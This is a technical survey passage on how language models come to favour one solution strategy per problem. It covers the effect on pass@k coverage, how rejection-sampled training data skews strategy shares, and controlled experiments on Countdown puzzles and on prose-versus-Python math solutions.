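The Jensen argument assumes that the share averages one half and is unrelated to which strategy works. If the model instead always gives A, the better strategy on the example problem, a share of 0.95, pass@10 is 0.88, compared with 0.67 for an even split. The argument also holds the success rates a and b fixed, although training that changes the share might change them too.

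When each strategy's success rate on a problem is known, balancing the strategies has no benefit. Pass@k rises with the single-sample success rate, so it is best to use the better strategy for every sample, however many are drawn. Jeong makes the equivalent point about temperature, crediting earlier work. Balance is useful when nobody knows which strategy is better, because it reduces the risk of relying on the worse one.

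*Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any number of strategies, moving samples towards more reliable ones cannot raise the average error rate. The paper also tests this with GPT-4o-mini on six problems from the AQuA dataset, generating 400 solutions per problem in each of three conditions. Compared with an even split across strategies, the proportion of correct solutions was higher when 250 of the 400 used the simplest strategy and lower when 250 used the most complex one. The experiment measures single-sample accuracy, so it doesn't show how uncertainty about which strategy is better affects coverage.

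To separate informed from uninformed skew, add an equal number of mirror-image problems that B solves 20% of the time and A never solves. A model can now have an overall share of 50% whether it leans the right way on every problem, the wrong way on every problem, or at random. Let d_x = a_x − b_x be the gap in success rates on problem x. When the overall share is one half,

average pass@1 = average of (a_x + b_x)/2 + Cov(w_x, d_x).

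The covariance measures whether A's share tends to be higher on the problems where A does better. With shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the covariance is 0.09 and pass@1 is 0.19 if the model always favours the better strategy. They are −0.09 and 0.01 if it always favours the worse one, and zero and 0.10 if it favours one at random.

For larger k, a positive covariance improves pass@k only if it outweighs the loss from the spread. If the model favours the better strategy on 60% of problems, its pass@1 is 0.118, compared with 0.10 for an even mix, but its pass@10 is 0.57, compared with 0.65. To match the even mix, the model must favour the better strategy on 71% of problems at k = 10, 94.5% at k = 30 and 99.99% at k = 100.

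An even split between the two strategies needs at most twice as many samples as using only the better one, because 2k samples include k attempts with the better strategy. In the example, a 95% chance of success takes 15 samples when the better strategy's share is 0.95, 29 when it is a steady 0.5, and 299 when it is 0.05.

### Whether real preferences track success

Two studies give indirect evidence that how often a model uses an approach can be a poor guide to how well the approach works. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) tested models on symbolic puzzles with several valid solutions. On puzzles with six solutions, three models gave the least common one in only 4–10% of attempts when free to choose, but in 95–100% when added facts ruled out the others. The models' preference also depended partly on presentation. When the prompt declared the possible values in reverse order,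 the solution that an ordered search would then reach first became more common by 38 to 42 percentage points. However, these were different correct answers rather than different strategies, and the added facts also made the puzzles easier.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying strategy choice in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*. They extracted strategies from human and model solutions to 4,895 competition problems, then gave individual strategies to two smaller models as guidance. Strategies that appeared often in the source solutions did not necessarily produce higher accuracy. The study doesn't directly measure the covariance between w_x and d_x, because it used aggregate frequencies in those solutions rather than the smaller models' own shares on each problem.

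Measuring that covariance requires reliable estimates of each strategy's success rate on each problem, because noise can easily make strategies look more specialised than they are. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of a vision-language model that differed only in their random seeds, and drew 16 answers from each copy per geometry problem. They counted a problem as covered if a copy solved it in at least 10% of attempts. Choosing the best copy for each problem appeared to raise coverage by 11.3 percentage points over the best single copy. But when they randomly shuffled each problem's correct and incorrect answers among the copies, the gap still averaged 9.6 points. Most of the apparent advantage could therefore come from choosing, for each problem, the copy that happened to score highest by chance.

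Dividing samples evenly is not always the best response to this uncertainty. *Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (2024) compared ways of dividing samples among inference settings. On LiveCodeBench, an even division solved 73.3% of the programming problems with eight samples, more than the best single setting solved with 512. On LiveBench, an even division did not beat the best single setting, but an optimised one did.

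### When the cost vanishes and when it is total

If A and B have the same success rate on a problem, skew has no effect. Uninformed skew also leaves the average success rate unchanged with one sample (k = 1). With more samples, the loss depends on whether the working strategy keeps any share. The table shows the example problem for shares of 0 or 1 and shares of 0.05 or 0.95, with the two values in each pair equally likely.

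| Samples (k) | Share 0 or 1 | Share 0.05 or 0.95 | Steady share 0.5 | Exact split | Always 0.95 on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.82 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

If strategy A's share is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.95, average pass@k is lower than with a constant share of 0.5. The gap peaks at about 0.33 near 30 samples, then shrinks towards zero. If A's share is zero, the model never solves the problem, however many samples are drawn. Average pass@k therefore cannot exceed 0.5 when the share is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

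Wu, Bai and colleagues prove a similar result for a model that uses one strategy on every problem. As the number of samples grows, the model's failure rate approaches zero only if the strategy has some chance of solving the type of problem it handles worst. Otherwise, the failure rate levels off at that type's share of all problems. In their example, the strategy has a 2% success rate on that type. If that rate were zero, the failure rate would level off at 25%.

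When A's share is close to zero but not zero, the failure rate can fall very slowly as more samples are drawn. If A's share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average failure rate in the running example is about 5% after 100 samples and 0.5% after 1,000, so reducing failures tenfold takes ten times as many samples. If A's share is always one half, the failure rate is already below 0.01% after 100 samples.

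Like top-p sampling, min-p sampling can reduce a small share to zero. It keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's (*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, 2026). If one token decides between two strategies with shares of 0.95 and 0.05, a fraction of 0.1 removes the rarer one. A user who would have needed 299 samples for a 95% chance of success then cannot succeed with any number of samples.

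## Dataset audits: how rejection sampling unbalances training data

Rejection sampling changes how often each strategy appears on each problem, because a strategy with a higher failure rate on the correctness check loses a larger share of its solutions.

### Generate, check and keep

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the basic loop. A model wrote out its reasoning for a set of problems with known answers, and a program discarded every solution whose final answer was wrong. The original model was fine-tuned on the rest, and the fine-tuned model then generated solutions for the next round. The model always picked its most likely next token, so each round gave at most one solution per problem. Problems that the model failed provided no training signal, so Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint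 before training.

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied a method they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning to GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They drew 100 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7, removed those with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Adding these to the human-written solutions used for training raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

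*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a standard method for training language-model agents. The pipeline in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) draws four candidates per query from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and ends up with about a million solutions.

Filtering training examples has clear benefits. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), GLM-4.6 scored an average of 0.421 on benchmarks after fine-tuning on 1,181 filtered examples, compared with 0.205 after fine-tuning on the same number of unfiltered ones.

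### How the check changes a strategy's share

Suppose the generating model uses strategy A in a fraction g_x of its attempts on problem x, where A and B succeed with probabilities a_x and b_x. A solution enters the dataset only if the model proposes it and it passes the check. With many attempts, A's share of the accepted solutions therefore approaches

s_x = g_x a_x / (g_x a_x + (1 − g_x) b_x).

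The check multiplies the odds of A against B in the proposals, g_x/(1 − g_x), by the ratio of success rates, a_x/b_x.

If a generator proposes strategies A and B equally often on every problem, but A succeeds in 60% of attempts across the problem set and B in 40%, then 60% of the accepted solutions use A. Wu and colleagues got almost exactly this ratio with their number puzzles, where 97,000 accepted solutions came from one search algorithm and 65,000 from the other.

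The imbalance on a single problem can be much larger. If strategies A and B are sampled equally often, and A succeeds 50% of the time and B 2%, A's share of the accepted samples is 0.5/0.52, or 96%.

Discarding a third of A's solutions at random, or giving each of them two-thirds of the weight in training, would make the totals 50/50. But it would only multiply A's odds by two-thirds on each problem, so odds of 25 to 1 would still be about 17 to 1.

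| Success rates of A and B on the problem | A's share after the check | A's share after balancing the totals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 2% | 96% | 94% |
| 60% and 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% and 40% | 33% | 25% |

Balancing the totals produces an even split only on the second problem. It barely changes the first and makes the last two less even. To get an even split on every problem, a dataset builder would have to weight A's solutions by b_x/a_x on each problem separately. No weighting works if B has no accepted solutions, which happens about 85% of the time with 16 attempts on the first problem.

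The tilt on each problem can be useful. When the generator proposes both strategies equally often, the odds among accepted solutions equal the ratio of the strategies' success rates, so the more common strategy is the one that works better. A model that learned the 96% share on the first problem would solve it in 48% of single attempts, compared with 26% for an even mix. The tilt is therefore informed skew, as long as the fine-tuned model is good at the same strategies as the generator.

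The mix of accepted solutions is harder to interpret when the generator favours one strategy. If it proposes strategy A nine times in ten and strategy B otherwise, and both work equally well, the accepted solutions also favour A by nine to one. The same ratio could arise if the generator proposed both equally often but A succeeded nine times as often as B. An auditor could use the rejected attempts to distinguish the two cases, but the finished dataset doesn't include them.

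Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) argue in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* that independent sampling followed by a correctness check over-represents the strategies a model already favours. According to the formula, the check leaves that preference unchanged when the strategies succeed equally often, but a small number of attempts can still miss the rarer strategy entirely. If the model proposes the rarer strategy 5% of the time, it will not appear in 81% of sets of four attempts.

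Repeated rounds of rejection sampling and fine-tuning compound any difference in success rates between strategies. Suppose each fine-tuned model reproduces its training shares exactly and generates the next round's candidates, while the success rates stay at 50% for A and 40% for B. The odds of A over B then grow by a factor of 1.25 per round, so an even start becomes a 90% share for A after ten rounds. Real models won't follow this calculation exactly, but *Progress or Regress?* (2024) gives some evidence that repeated self-training mostly changes how often a model produces solutions it could already find. The paper found that the first-round model, when sampled enough times, solved nearly all the problems that models appeared to learn to solve in later rounds.

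### Keeping one accepted solution

Even a dataset with the right shares loses most of this information if its builders keep only one accepted solution per problem. If they choose that solution at random, the problem with a 96% share will nearly always get an A solution, while a problem on which both strategies work equally well is equally likely to get A or B. Readers of the dataset can't tell that the first choice is informative and the second is arbitrary, because each problem has just one solution. Training on the second kind of problem is the coin-toss case from the theory above.

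Many pipelines don't choose at random which sample to keep. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a system that samples several lines of reasoning for each recommendation and scores each one by how much it raises the probability of the correct item. It keeps only the highest-scoring one, and only if that score is positive, so it discards the runner-up even when the two scores are nearly equal.

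*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains models to answer questions about weather data. It keeps up to two correct solutions per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter text. Such rules can turn a balanced set of solutions into one dominated by a single strategy. Suppose strategies A and B each get eight attempts per question, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and A's solutions are always shorter. At least one of A's attempts succeeds on 99.6% of questions, so a rule that keeps the shortest correct solution almost always selects A. If the rule keeps the two shortest, both use A on 96% of questions.

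*OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports that filtering its generated solutions by length or difficulty lowered performance, and attributes this to a loss of answer diversity. The developers kept all 583,000 examples instead. But filtering also made the dataset smaller, which could explain part of the drop.

Keeping more solutions per question doesn't always raise benchmark scores. *OpenThoughts* (2025) describes the construction of OpenThoughts3, a large public reasoning dataset. In its mathematics tests, one answer per question gave the best results and 16 came second. In code and science, several answers per question did at least as well as one. The developers chose 16 because it let them enlarge the dataset without finding new questions.

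### Hard problems drop out of the data

Rejection sampling also causes an imbalance between problems, and would do so even if only one strategy existed. If the generator attempts each problem 100 times, a problem it solves 90% of the time yields about 90 solutions, while a problem it solves 1% of the time yields about one.

The two imbalances can interact, because problems with more accepted solutions count for more in the overall strategy share. Suppose strategy A succeeds on 90% of attempts at an easy problem and 2% at a hard one, while strategy B succeeds on 70% and 10%. If both strategies are tried equally often on each problem, A provides 53% of all accepted solutions, but B provides 83% of those for the hard problem.

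*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the imbalance between problems in part of MetaMathQA, then a leading synthetic dataset for mathematics. MetaMathQA's builders had used GPT-3.5 to generate several solutions for each training problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems that humans had graded from Level 1 to Level 5, the hardest. Level 5 was the largest group in the original collection, but 51.1% of its problems were missing from the generated data because GPT-3.5 had produced no correct solution to them. Level 5 supplied only 10.5% of the generated solutions.

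Tong and colleagues traced the loss to giving every problem the same number of attempts. The missing problems may have been solvable with more attempts. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a model with seven billion parameters, solved 90% of a sample of MATH test problems at least once when it had a little over 100 attempts at each.

They proposed two remedies. The first, Uniform, samples until every problem has the same number of correct solutions, set at 40. The second, Prop2Diff, makes the number of correct solutions proportional to the problem's difficulty, measured as the proportion of attempts that fail. The hardest problems get up to 192 correct solutions and every problem gets at least one. Both methods stop at a maximum number of attempts. Each produced about 590,000 examples, and models trained on them did better across six benchmarks than models trained on an equally large set from ordinary rejection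 sampling.

*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme that takes less compute because it retries only the problems with no correct solution so far, for example with 2 attempts, then 10, then 100. A problem with a 1% success rate has a 2% chance of entering the dataset after the first round and a 68% chance after all three. It usually enters with only one or two solutions, so the scheme restores hard problems to the dataset, but often with just one strategy each.

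Later results are mixed on whether adding hard problems helps. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B averaged about 39% accuracy over six benchmarks when trained on 100,000 examples from ordinary rejection sampling, and about 40% when trained on 590,000 DART-Math examples. With DeepSeekMath-7B as the starting model, the smaller set did slightly better, averaging 50.2% against 49.4%. The two datasets used different solution generators and partly different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resampling.

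*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that including hard problems in reinforcement learning could reduce small models' accuracy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of Level 4 problems after training on Levels 1 to 3 alone, and 24.9% after training on all five levels.

The imbalance remains common in newer data. When Deng and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on DeepMath, a more recent problem collection, it solved about 40% of the problems on almost every attempt and failed about 18% on almost every attempt. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) describes how the imbalance grows over repeated rounds of self-training, as models produce more solutions to easy problems and fewer to those they can't yet solve reliably.

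Neither of Tong and colleagues' remedies changes the strategy shares within a problem, because the correctness check shifts the odds between strategies by the same factor however many solutions the builders collect. If Uniform collects 40 correct solutions to the problem that strategy A solves 50% of the time and strategy B 2%, about 38 of them will use A.

### How many strategies the accepted solutions contain

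Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, examined the variety of strategies in OpenThoughts3, which has 16 solutions for each of its 53,125 mathematics problems. They started with 10,000 problems and removed those whose solutions averaged more than 14,000 tokens. They then used Qwen3-14B to discard solutions that didn't end in a clear final answer. About 1,600 problems still had at least ten solutions.

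The same model summarised each solution in three to five steps and judged whether the summaries for a problem included at least two core methods. Substitution and elimination were treated as the same method for solving equations, but counting cases directly and counting the complement were treated as different methods. For 58% of the problems, all the remaining solutions followed essentially the same strategy.

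Ju and colleagues had no reference answers and filtered only for length, clarity and completeness, so a correctness check cannot have caused this. The generator's proposals were probably one-sided before filtering. In the formula above, if g_x is 1, then s_x is also 1 whatever the success rates, because a check can remove solutions but cannot add a missing strategy.

The 58% figure has two other weaknesses as a measure of skew. Some problems have only one sensible method, and the limit on length may have favoured such problems. The figure also depends on the judge. Ju and colleagues tested a similar judge, which compares two solutions at a time, against human annotations. When instructed to look for finer differences, that judge found different methods in only 27% of 100 randomly chosen pairs, each from a different problem.

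Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, dealt with the first weakness by selecting problems with several known methods. They used GPT-5.2 to generate four approaches to each MATH problem, ran a smaller model on the problem with each approach, and used GPT-5.2 again to check that the successful approaches were distinct. This left 469 problems with at least three working approaches. To test GPT-5.2 as a judge, they had people label 80 pairs of solutions as using the same approach or different ones. GPT-5.2's labels matched the final human labels on 85% of the pairs, and the human annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

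On 150 of these problems, 16 correct solutions from the base model Qwen2.5-3B covered an average of 2.30 approaches, and 16 from the 7B version covered 1.96. After standard reinforcement learning, both averages were about 1.8. A rejection-sampling pipeline would accept these solutions, which typically omit at least one approach that works. The selected problems were fairly easy, since every version of the 3B model had to solve each one at least 16 times. The averages also don't show how evenly the solutions were divided, so two approaches could mean eight solutions each or fifteen and one.

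Yuan and colleagues had seen signs of the same problem in 2023. Their largest model, LLaMA-33B, produced 88.7 correct solutions per problem out of 100, but only 2.78 distinct lists of equations. LLaMA-7B produced 53.3 correct solutions and 5.25 distinct lists. They counted the same equations in a different order as distinct, so the number of real strategies was probably lower. They attributed the larger model's lack of variety to overfitting, because it had already trained on these problems. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased LLaMA-33B's distinct lists to 4.77 but reduced its correct solutions by about six per problem.

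Pooling solutions from four smaller models, with 100 attempts each, gave 12.84 distinct lists per problem. Part of that increase comes from making four times as many attempts. If the count for LLaMA-7B kept growing at the rate seen between 50 and 100 attempts, it would reach about 9 at 400 attempts.

More varied proposals can also recover some of the hard problems that rejection sampling loses. Gurung and colleagues collected 1,833 programming problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four new independent attempts per problem, the model solved 42 of them, and raising the temperature to 1.5 increased this to 60. When the model first listed different approaches in a decision tree and then followed a different branch in each attempt, it solved 155.

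*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports a similar gain on 32,737 mathematics problems that a model had solved at most once in four attempts. Ordinary sampling found a correct solution to 23.75% of them, and adding random vectors to the model's input raised this to 49.68% with the same number of attempts. Both studies selected problems on which ordinary sampling had done badly, so the gain is probably smaller on a typical problem set.

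## Controlled experiment: number puzzles solved by two search algorithms

Wu and colleagues tested whether unbalanced training data makes language models favour one strategy per problem. They fine-tuned models on number puzzles whose solutions came from two search programs. They knew which program had produced each solution, so they could change the balance between the two in the training data. They could also tell from a model's answer which program it was imitating. The work later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

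### The puzzle and the two searches

In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines several starting numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, if the starting numbers are 10, 10, 4 and 6 and the target is 16, one solution is (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 6.

Each step replaces two numbers with one result, so a puzzle with four numbers takes three steps. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, had earlier used Countdown to teach a language model to search. They count four operations for every pair of numbers, which gives 24 options for the first step, 12 for the second and 4 for the third, or 1,152 sequences in all.

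A depth-first search takes a first step, then a second, then a third. If the result is wrong, it goes back to the latest point with an untried option and continues from there. A breadth-first search tries every first step before any second step, and every second step before any third. Either search would find a solution, if one exists, given time to try all 1,152 sequences.

A language model has to write out everything it tries, however, and with five starting numbers a search can take 60,000 tokens. Gandhi and colleagues therefore used programs that score the remaining numbers after each step and drop the unpromising branches, which is known as pruning. One score is the distance between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. The other is the distance between that sum and the nearest factor of the target. The table shows the first score for six opening steps in one of their examples,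 where the starting numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target is 18.

| First step | Numbers left | Sum | Distance from 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 − 44 = 30 | 24, 36, 30 | 90 | 72 |
| 44 − 36 = 8 | 74, 24, 8 | 106 | 88 |
| 74 − 36 = 38 | 24, 44, 38 | 106 | 88 |
| 44 − 24 = 20 | 74, 36, 20 | 130 | 112 |
| 74 − 24 = 50 | 36, 44, 50 | 130 | 112 |
| 74 + 24 = 98 | 36, 44, 98 | 178 | 160 |

The breadth-first program keeps only a fixed number of branches, between one and five. In this example it keeps the first five rows, tries five second steps after each, and reaches 18 on its 31st operation, with 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. It drops the last row, which also leads to a solution (36 + 44 = 80, then 98 − 80 = 18).

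The depth-first program drops any branch whose distance exceeds a threshold, which Gandhi and colleagues set equal to the target. With a threshold of 18, it drops every possible first step in this puzzle, because even the best one leaves a distance of 72. Depth-first search therefore fails on a puzzle that breadth-first search solves. High targets favour depth-first search. With a target of 150, the depth-first program keeps any branch whose numbers add up to 300 or less, while the breadth-first program still keeps only its few best branches.

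Wu and colleagues used the same kind of pruning and limited the length of the search, so each algorithm could solve some puzzles that the other almost never solved.

### Training data and test puzzles

For each training puzzle, Wu and colleagues picked a random target from 1 to 200 and four starting numbers that could reach it. They then chose depth-first or breadth-first search with equal probability, picked one of the scoring rules, ran the program and discarded the result if the search failed. Depth-first search succeeded more often, so the final dataset of about 163,000 puzzles had 97,000 depth-first solutions (60%) and 65,000 breadth-first ones. Allowing for rounding, the two counts add up to the total, so each puzzle came with a single solution.

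The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which had received only general pre-training. Each training example contained the puzzle, the full search and the final list of operations. Training ran for four epochs, so a model saw each puzzle four times, always solved with the same algorithm.

The experiment used two test sets. The natural set had 500 random puzzles with targets the models had not seen. The adversarial set contained only puzzles on which one of the two search programs succeeded in less than 5% of runs and the other in at least 5%. A user who doesn't know which algorithm works on such a puzzle has to try both.

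### The share of breadth-first search on each puzzle

Wu and colleagues sampled the trained models repeatedly on each test puzzle and plotted a histogram of the fraction of answers that used breadth-first search. The models used mostly depth-first search on many puzzles and mostly breadth-first search on many others. A model that had learned only the overall mix would have used breadth-first search about 40% of the time on every puzzle, producing a single peak near 0.4.

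Misclassified answers are an unlikely explanation. The first few steps of an answer show which algorithm it uses, because after the first result a depth-first search moves on to a second step, while a breadth-first search tries another first step. Wu and colleagues also plotted the same histogram for mode-conditioned models, from which they requested equal numbers of answers with each algorithm. Those shares clustered around 0.5. The equal requests largely guarantee this result, but it confirms that their classification can detect an even mix.

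This finding is compatible with that of Gandhi and colleagues, although they had concluded that a smaller model did not predominantly use any one strategy. They trained the model, which had 250 million parameters, from scratch on searches by 12 programs, and based their conclusion on how many of the same partial results the model and each program visited. The overlap, averaged over all puzzles, ranged from 0.27 to 0.57. A model that sticks to one program on each puzzle, and to different programs on different puzzles, could produce the same averages.

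Wu and colleagues describe the gains from larger models as minimal, although even 7 billion parameters is small by current standards.

### Equal numbers of solutions from each algorithm

Rejection sampling had left more depth-first search solutions in the dataset, so Wu and colleagues also trained models on a version with equal numbers of solutions from the two algorithms. The histogram became less skewed, but on many puzzles the models still used one algorithm far more than the other. Pass@k did not improve. An earlier preprint, *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Compute Scaling*, plots this comparison for the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models and shows no gain on either test set.

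The milder histogram suggests that the overall imbalance contributes to the skew, but the imbalance can't be the main cause, because much of the skew remained without it.

A 60/40 mix would reduce coverage only slightly compared with an even mix. Suppose only one algorithm works on each puzzle, it succeeds in 20% of attempts, and each algorithm is the working one on half the puzzles. With ten samples per puzzle, using a 60/40 mix on every puzzle solves 64.4% of them on average, and using a 50/50 mix solves 65.1%. A difference this small would hardly show up on a pass@k curve. If Wu and colleagues balanced the data by discarding surplus depth-first solutions, they also lost about a fifth of their training puzzles, which could have offset a small gain.

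The test does not fully rule out rejection sampling as a cause, because the correctness check also skews the two algorithms' shares of the solutions to individual puzzles, and balancing the totals barely reduces a strong skew. A model trained on the balanced data could therefore favour one algorithm on some puzzles because it has learned the true shares for those puzzles.

The remaining skew has at least two possible sources: the check's effect on puzzles that suit one algorithm, and the arbitrary choice of a single solution on puzzles that suit both. Training on every search, including the failed ones, would separate them. The coin toss would then decide the algorithm for each puzzle whether or not it works, so any strong skew in the trained model would have to come from the arbitrary choice. Gandhi and colleagues kept failed searches, and only about 57% of their 500,000 examples reach the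 target, but they did not measure each strategy's share on individual puzzles.

### Whether the models favour the algorithm that works

The models could have used the puzzle's target, which is part of the prompt, to decide which strategy to favour. Under the pruning rules that Gandhi and colleagues describe, low targets put depth-first search at a disadvantage. If Wu and colleagues used the same threshold, breadth-first solutions should be more common at low targets in their accepted data, and a model could learn to favour breadth-first search on those puzzles.

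Wu and colleagues ran both search programs on the puzzles to build the adversarial set, but they did not compare how often the model used each strategy on a puzzle with how often each program solved it. Their pass@k results give only indirect evidence, by comparing the model trained on both algorithms with two models, each trained on one algorithm and sampled equally.

Single-sample accuracy suggests that the skew contains little useful information about which algorithm will work. On an adversarial puzzle, a model that always picked the working algorithm would succeed about twice as often per attempt as an even split, which spends half its attempts on an algorithm that almost never works. Yet the ordinary models' pass@1 was only comparable to the separate models' or slightly higher. On the natural set, even a slight advantage could come from favouring depth-first search on every puzzle, because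 it is better on average there. If depth-first search succeeds in 60% of attempts and the other algorithm in 40%, using depth-first search 60% of the time on every puzzle gives a pass@1 of 52%, compared with 50% for an even split.

With 1,024 samples, the ordinary models fell behind the separate models by up to 8% on the natural set and up to 20% on the adversarial set. A mild skew toward one algorithm can't explain a gap that persists through so many samples. If the working algorithm succeeds in 20% of attempts, a model would have to use it in only about 0.3% of samples for all 1,024 to fail half the time. So on some puzzles, the ordinary models probably almost never used the algorithm that works.

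But this can't have happened on most of the adversarial puzzles. If the models had used only one algorithm on each puzzle and picked it without regard to which one worked, they would have failed on about half of the puzzles that an even split can solve. A gap of 20% or less means either that the models usually still used the working algorithm in at least a small share of attempts, or that they favoured it more often than not. The near-tie in pass@1 makes the first explanation more likely, but only a comparison on individual puzzles could show which is correct.

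The gap might also have a cause unrelated to choosing an algorithm, because a model that learns two algorithms might carry out each of them less well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, trained 54 small models from scratch on Countdown searches and found that an equal mixture of the two algorithms was especially hard for some designs. Their large, wide models reached only 42% accuracy on it when they encoded each token's absolute position in the text, compared with 54% with rotary encoding, which depends on the distance between tokens. Qwen2.5 models use rotary encoding, so this problem should affect them less. Poor execution would also have lowered the ordinary models' pass@1, but their pass@1 was no lower than that of the separate models.

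Wu and colleagues also ran a control that bears on whether the skew is arbitrary. They divided the training data into two random halves, trained a model on each, and split the samples between the two models. If chance features of the data decide which algorithm a model favours on a puzzle, the two models should sometimes favour different ones, and using both should recover some of the lost coverage. The random division sometimes improved pass@k but did not outperform the division by algorithm. This is weak evidence that the skew is arbitrary, because two models trained on different data will also make different mistakes for many other reasons.

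### How far the result extends

Wu and colleagues show the skew in a histogram and describe it in words. They do not give the variance of the shares or the percentage of puzzles above 90% or below 10%, so readers cannot tell from the text how much of the skew the balanced data removed. They also do not examine how the histogram changes with sampling temperature. The appendix to the November 2025 version adds experiments on the amount of training data, but these use mathematics problems from OpenThoughts3 rather than Countdown.

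Wu and colleagues also report results only after four epochs of training, so the experiment doesn't test whether the skew grows with repeated passes over the data, as the results with image classifiers suggest it might.

Countdown is also a simplified case, with exactly two strategies, both produced by programs, that differ from nearly the first step. Human and model solutions to mathematics problems can mix methods or change method halfway, and a problem may have five workable approaches or only one. The skew could be milder in such data, because a model that starts with one method can still switch to another, or worse, because there are more methods that the model might rarely use.

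The main gap in the experiment is that Wu and colleagues never trained a model on both algorithms' solutions to the same puzzle. Each training puzzle came with one solution, and they varied how many of these solutions came from each algorithm.

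## Controlled experiments: one solution style per problem against both styles

Nguyen and colleagues ran the comparison that the Countdown experiment lacks. They fine-tuned language models on school-level word problems, with half the solutions written in prose and half in Python. One dataset had solutions in only one style for each problem, and the other had solutions in both. Models trained on one style per problem learned to favour one style on each new problem, and their coverage fell as training went on. Models trained on both styles kept using both and lost little coverage.

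The comparison tests a broader explanation of why a model's coverage can fall during fine-tuning while its single-sample accuracy rises. Nguyen and colleagues also tested this explanation on an artificial task, where they could remove the difficult choice from the solutions.

### The fork-in-the-road hypothesis

A worked solution records what its author did but often leaves out why. Nguyen and colleagues call a point in a solution a "fork in the road" when several continuations are possible and the preceding text doesn't explain why the solution takes one of them. They propose that a model can't learn a general rule for such a choice, so it relies on incidental cues that predict the choice in the training set. With further training, the model increasingly picks the branch those cues predict, and the alternatives gradually disappear from its samples.

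*Reasoning modes*, a web article about the same research, gives the example of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adds one. The rest is routine. Dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors are not on the list. But nothing earlier in the proof explains why anyone would think of multiplying the primes.

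The choice between prose and Python is a fork that affects the whole solution. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the choice may have reflected annotators' preferences or how the dataset was assembled. The model can't learn the reason because it isn't in the text. If a solution began by explaining the choice, there would be no fork, because the model could learn the explanation.

Gandhi and colleagues, working on Countdown, also started from the idea that a polished solution leaves out the search that produced it. They included dead ends in the training text so that a model could recover from a mistake within a single answer. Nguyen and colleagues instead ask whether separate answers to the same problem take different approaches.

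### An arithmetic task with a blind first step

The artificial task uses a star graph, in which several paths run outwards from a central node and only one of them reaches the goal. Nguyen and colleagues turned the paths into chains of equations. *Reasoning modes* gives a small example, in which the question is the value of x:

n = 10; m = n + 12; l = n + 19; k = m + 3; j = l + 17; h = k + 4; x = j + 2.

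Two chains start at n. One runs through m and k to h, and the other through l and j to x. A forward solution starts at n and computes l = 29, j = 46 and x = 48. Immediately after n, a solver could compute either m or l, but only l leads to x.

A reverse solution starts from the target, x. It substitutes j = l + 17 into x = j + 2 to get x = l + 19, then substitutes l = n + 19 to get x = n + 38, which is 48. Each variable has only one defining equation, so working backwards never requires choosing between branches.

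The real problems had two chains of ten steps each, with 21 variables in all and the equations in shuffled order. In one of them, both chains start at v and the problem is to find g. A forward solution can compute either b or o first. To find out that b leads to g, a solver has to trace the equations back from g through i, p, t, x, a, h, f and m.

The prompt therefore determines the right branch, but language models have great difficulty learning to find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the star-graph task to show why. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. Once b appears in the solution, the model can predict the next variable by looking for the equation that uses b. It can predict every later step the same way without learning to plan a route, and the first step alone provides too little guidance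 to teach it to plan.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that Transformers, the usual design for language models, failed on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on. Mamba, a different network design, also failed. Training the models to predict several future tokens at once, without showing them the earlier ones, overcame the failure in some settings.

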